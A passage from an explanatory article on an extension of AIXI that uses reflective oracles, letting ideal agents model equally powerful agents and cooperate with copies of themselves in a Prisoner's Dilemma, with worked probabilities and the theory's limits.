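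It relies on a reflective oracle to include agents as powerful as itself. This imaginary device, proposed by Benja Fallenstein and colleagues in 2015, answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 more than half the time?", even about programs that use the oracle. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, in which case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

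With this device, the hypotheses include all computable universes and universes that contain other agents of the same kind. The true hypothesis then has a positive weight, and the agents can learn to predict each other correctly, including each other's predictions about them.

The new agents also treat their own choices as evidence about what others will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that takes the other's choice as fixed does better by defecting, whatever that choice is. But an agent that is sure its copy will choose as it does expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Even without certainty, cooperating is better here whenever the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7, or about 71%.

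A preference for short programs makes the agent take such similarities seriously. Suppose the agent's own program takes 1,000 bits, and 20 more bits are enough to specify that the other player runs the same program. Before seeing any evidence, the agent then gives about a one in a million chance that the other player is a copy, compared with 1 in $2^{1000}$ if the program had to be guessed bit by bit. After twenty matching moves, each of which a different player would have made half the time, the odds are about even.

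This work removes a flaw in AIXI as a definition and as an upper bound, because an ideal agent ought to be able to recognise its equals. But philosophers still disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate merely because doing so is evidence that the other player will cooperate too. The work also brings AIXI no closer to something we could build, since no computer can act as a reflective oracle.

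Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless see a link between the theory and current AI systems, many of which are built on models that predict both observations and actions. Agents running on the same model are also similar to each other in the way the theory describes. Researchers can test, without an oracle, whether such agents cooperate more readily with copies of themselves than with other agents.
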